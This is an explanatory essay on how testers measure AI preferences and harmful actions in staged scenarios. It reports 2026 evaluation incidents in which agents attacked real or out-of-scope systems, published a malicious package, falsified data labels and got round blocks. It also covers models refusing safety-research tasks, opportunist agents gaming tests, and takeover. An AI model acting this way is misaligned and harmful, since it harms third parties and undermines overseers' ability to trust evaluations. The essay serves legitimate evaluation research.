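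Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for whole instructions that steer a model without mentioning its task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, a filter removed any containing words related to the task, and the program asked for variations on the best five. After three rounds of variation, the search had found instructions about tone, ritual or persona that changed how models performed. They raised the largest model's average accuracy on seven tests to 73%, compared with 60% for a standard instruction to reason step by step.

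Some of these instructions also made models pick the first-listed answer more often than the direct command "Always pick the first answer" did. The search that produced them used themes of coming first, so they were closer to hints than to noise. Swapping the order of the options would reveal this particular effect, since the model would still pick whichever came first.

Swapping the order doesn't help if the cue belongs to one of the options and moves with it. An optimised image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, each with a small effect on the answer, and the search lines up those effects as Boix-Adsera and Tessler lined up animals. The search favours anything that makes the model pick the image, including flaws in the question. In the example of the green and brown eggs, the smooth paint was an accident, but an optimiser would search for such a cue.

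Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that prompts built for one model often pushed others in the same direction, so agreement between models doesn't show whether a choice reflects a preference or a response to a cue. A tester needs trials in which the two would lead to different results.

| Trial | If the model favours what the input describes or depicts | If the input only pushes the model to pick it |
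|---|---|---|
| Ask which option the model would rather avoid | It picks the other option | It may still pick the optimised input |
| Reword an optimised text but keep the scene | The text still wins | Its lead shrinks or disappears |
| Place the input beside a choice between two unrelated options | The choice barely changes | The choice may shift |

The optimised texts should do better than the images in the second trial, because anyone can read them and write another description of a cosy afternoon. If a model prefers each of ten such descriptions, all by different writers, to a cure for cancer, it prefers the scene and not one particular string of words. A tester can't easily tell what to keep when making a new version of an image, so the evidence that a model favours the images' content is weaker.

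A tester can also ask about each ordinary pair in both orders and after several unrelated introductions, to see how much the answer depends on the context. A win rate of 76% after every introduction is a much better basis for prediction than one of 99% after some and 53% after others, even if the second also averages 76%.

### Inputs that a model would most avoid

Reversing the search produces *dysphorics*, inputs that a model disfavours as strongly as possible. Ren and his co-workers made some to check that their measures could fall as well as rise. Models shown such images wrote bleak text, and when the researchers asked one about the future, it answered only "grim". The share of confidently negative experiences nearly tripled. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* newsletter, models judged dysphorics worse than large-scale nuclear war.

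The researchers warn against work of this kind "without strong community buy-in" and say that nobody should scale it up by default, because it is uncertain whether AI systems can suffer. Ren told Gioino that if these systems were conscious, inducing misery in them would be "a quite wrong thing to do". Nobody has shown that they are conscious, but the possible harm is serious, and testers can learn a good deal about aversions without taking the risk.

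The red egg that gulls pecked at didn't have to be the most repellent object a gull could meet to reveal an aversion. A tester can likewise offer a model mildly unwelcome options, such as a dull task or a rude user, and titrate each one against something welcome. This doesn't measure responses to the most unwelcome options, so the tester should not claim to know how the model would respond to them.

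## Staged actions for AI systems

In a forced choice, a language model only names the option it would take, but an AI agent can carry it out, for example by deleting files or breaking into another computer. To find out whether an agent would do something harmful, testers build a setting in which the harmful action is available but has no real effect. The files might be copies, and a second program might write the replies that a real network would send. Such a setting is a *staged scenario*, and the harmful action in it is a constructed option, like the giant egg.

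The size, shape and colour of a wooden egg make a gull roll it into its nest, even though the egg will never hatch. The gull needn't believe anything about the egg to respond this way. An agent's choice, by contrast, may depend on what it expects the action to cause. Someone who would never shoot a person may shoot hundreds in a video game, so we would learn nothing about their readiness to kill by counting those shots.

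### How a test can favour the wrong system

Let *p* be the probability an agent assigns to the setting being real, as inferred from its choices. Let *R* be the value it puts on a harmful action if the setting is real, and *T* the value if the setting is a test. The agent takes the action when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*T* is greater than zero. The table gives invented values for three agents.

| Agent | *R* | *T* | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.95 |
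|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: avoids real harm, but plays to win in a game | −50 | 10 | acts | refrains | refrains |
| Opportunist: wants what the harm would bring, but expects testers to correct it | 10 | −50 | refrains | refrains | acts |
| Task-driven: wants only to finish the task | 10 | 10 | acts | acts | acts |

If all of a tester's scenarios look staged, with *p* around 0.1, she will see the careful agent do harm and the opportunist behave perfectly, and she will rank them in the wrong order.

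She can't set *p* directly, but she can vary in steps how real the scene looks and record how often the agent does harm at each step. This gives a response gradient with realism as the varied feature. As realism increases, the rate of harm should fall for the careful agent, stay level for the task-driven one, and rise for the opportunist, though only near the top of the scale. With these values, the careful agent stops doing harm at a *p* of about 0.17, and the opportunist starts at about 0.83.

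### Staged attacks and shortcuts

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the results. The exercises were hard, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models wrote every reply Astra received, so it couldn't reach a real system.

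In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The wording of the instructions evidently has a large effect on this model, though the more explicit wording did not eliminate the behaviour. With only two cases, the true rate under that wording could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

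Like many recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and testers can read it. AISI looked closely at runs that were more likely to lead to attacks. In all of them, Astra considered which systems it was allowed to touch, and it often attacked others anyway. It also often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra, like the careful agent, attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets.

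OpenAI also ran staged tests, comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One used *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI picked especially difficult exercises and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack.

| Staged option | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
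|---|---|---|
| Attack the system with the planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Look for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Get round a second model that has just blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Follow improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra looks much safer than the older model in OpenAI's test, but UK AISI reports that in its simulations Astra attacked outside software projects more often than previous OpenAI models did. Both laboratories offered a forbidden shortcut during a difficult hacking exercise. OpenAI's planted flag was in the exercise's own environment, while AISI's targets were on a simulated internet. The claim that Astra "stays within its limits" is therefore too broad, as "herring gulls prefer green" was, and testers have to specify the limit and the setting.

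Refusals complicate these rates further. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. If it refuses 60 of 100 runs and sabotages none, the tester has only 40 runs in which it could have done so. A model may also refuse because it is suspicious of the scenario, so the remaining 40 may be the runs in which it was least suspicious, or they may just be the most routine tasks.

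Describing the consequences of an action can change what a model does. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels, although the earlier rate would predict about 34 runs with falsified labels. Astra may have been avoiding the harm, but the explanation also strongly hinted at what was being tested, so an agent trying only to pass the test would have responded in the same way.

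### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. In Apollo's scenarios, Astra's reasoning mentioned this in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% when it reasoned at maximum length. Apollo had only a few days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

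A model may remark that a test looks artificial and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore separates *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another model reads the reasoning and decides which label applies, but OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

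Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is also becoming harder to interpret. Astra can control what appears in its reasoning better than Sol could, and it can do more without writing any reasoning. A low count of mentions could mean that the model rarely suspects a test or that it rarely writes down its suspicions.

Testers can reduce suspicion by starting from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. A program simulated the replies from the employees' files and tools. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol took 73.

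To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI gave a model pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; if the simulations had been perfect copies, the rate would have been 50%. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

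Like a test with natural eggs, this method can't reveal a preference for an action that the employees' tasks never allow. A scenario built to offer such an action usually looks stranger, so testers often have to give up some realism to study the actions that matter most.

### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

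In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but didn't stop, and in two it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. An unnamed research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and attacked other organisations' machines. It stopped when it recognised a real company.

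Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this view and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

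The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in its reasoning at only 1% of its steps.

Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies hadn't read the prompt's statement that there was no internet, which gave the original model good reason to think the systems it reached were simulated. But the prompt doesn't explain why the model's answers changed over time. The investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, after more than a thousand further steps on the real internet, almost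 none did. The model was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when the investigators described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%).

The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July account. When the investigators re-ran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of the repeats, so the single original run was unusual.

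The same confusion can arise without a false statement in the prompt. In late July, AISI deliberately gave agents live internet access during two cyber exercises so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. In its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the internet across 122 attempts, some of them directed at real people. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

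It is unclear whether these agents believed their targets were simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers did not yet know when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Making a scene look more or less real

The investigators at Anthropic went back to a chosen moment in their records, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times, which no ethologist can do with a gull. The altered versions served as dummies that differed from the original only in the evidence that the scene was real.

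Researchers made the network's replies to Mythos 5 look either more genuine or more fake. When the model was about to commit itself to the malicious package, evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. This is the level gradient of the task-driven agent, and it shows why a count of written remarks about testing can be a poor guide to behaviour.

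The model's response did change at the top of the gradient, however. With an added line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A task-driven agent would have carried on. Mythos 5 may avoid harm that it can't deny is real, while treating any remaining doubt as permission. Or it may have read the line as an instruction to stop. Either way, a scenario with mixed signals and one with an unmistakable label would give testers opposite impressions of the model.

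The research model responded more like the careful agent. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with an invented one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped attacking. They also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model stopped in every run, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never did. Neutral words raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. The neutral version is a control, like the widowbird tails that Andersson cut and glued back at their original length.

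Whether the attack seemed authorised affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than whether the scenario seemed real. The model already recognised that the company was real, and adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

An agent's own recent actions also influenced what it did next. The investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of runs. After one step of its own work following the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three steps in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A short scenario that presents the temptation straight after the rules could therefore make an agent look much more obedient than it would be on the second day of a job.

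The investigators also tried to detect the models' suspicions from their internal activity, using a tool that turns the activity into sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these steps (19%), the tool's description included a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can include made-up details.

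Finally, they built a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An agent that acts harmfully only in simulations would write this, but so would one that finds a reason to call every environment simulated. Fresh copies with no task to finish could help distinguish the two. If they judge the replica real while the working agent calls it fake, the task probably influenced the agent's conclusion.

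### From safe options to dangerous ones

The most dangerous action that testers worry about is a takeover, in which an AI system gains so much power that people can no longer stop it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that how a system behaves when it has no real chance of a takeover doesn't show what it would do if it had one. This could be true even of an honest system, which might have a latent preference for using power in a way that has never been possible for it, just as the imaginary shorebird has a latent preference for giant eggs it has never met.

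The difficulty is worse if the system is an opportunist, because it holds back when it suspects a test. More capable systems will probably be better at spotting tests, so fewer scenarios would reach the value of *p* at which they act. An experimenter who is wrong about a giant egg can repeat the experiment, but a successful takeover by an AI system would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

In essays of the same year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how far good conduct on safe options might generalise to dangerous ones. There are good reasons to think that the first could help testers predict the second. If a system isn't changing its behaviour for the testers, predicting from safe options to dangerous ones is an ordinary problem, like predicting from a 140 mm egg to a 150 mm one. Testers can practise by predicting conduct at slightly higher stakes and checking the results.

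An opportunist also has to recognise every test to avoid detection, so testers need only one convincing scene. How much this helps depends on how many scenes are convincing. Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the falsification rate in those runs below about 0.015%. If only 1% of the runs had seemed real to the model, 200 would be informative, and the rate among them could be as high as 1.5%. If none had seemed real, the runs would provide no evidence about an opportunist.

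The incidents of 2026 support the more hopeful view for one type of failure. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did, and the replica readily reproduced the behaviour. Its pre-release tests had missed the problem because none combined mixed signals about realism with a task that had no solution within bounds. This is the search problem again, which testers can fix by varying more features. But staged scenarios most easily catch agents that do harm openly in pursuit of a task, so finding such agents is little evidence of whether any model hides its actions or pursues other goals.

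The disagreement can be framed in terms of the Groningen egg tests, where the effects of size and colour added up. Suppose testers measure how often an agent takes a harmful action and get these invented rates.

| | Staged | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 20% | 10% |
| High stakes | 4% | not testable |

Realism halves the rate at low stakes. If it has the same effect at high stakes, the missing figure is 2%, and testers can predict it without creating the situation. The prediction fails for an opportunist, which has nothing to gain from a small real harm and would show 0% in all three measured cells. Testers can check the assumption at moderate stakes, where a real mistake would be harmful but reversible. If realism keeps halving the rate as the stakes rise, the prediction for the next level up becomes more credible. An opportunist that waits for a chance at a takeover would pass all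 of these checks.
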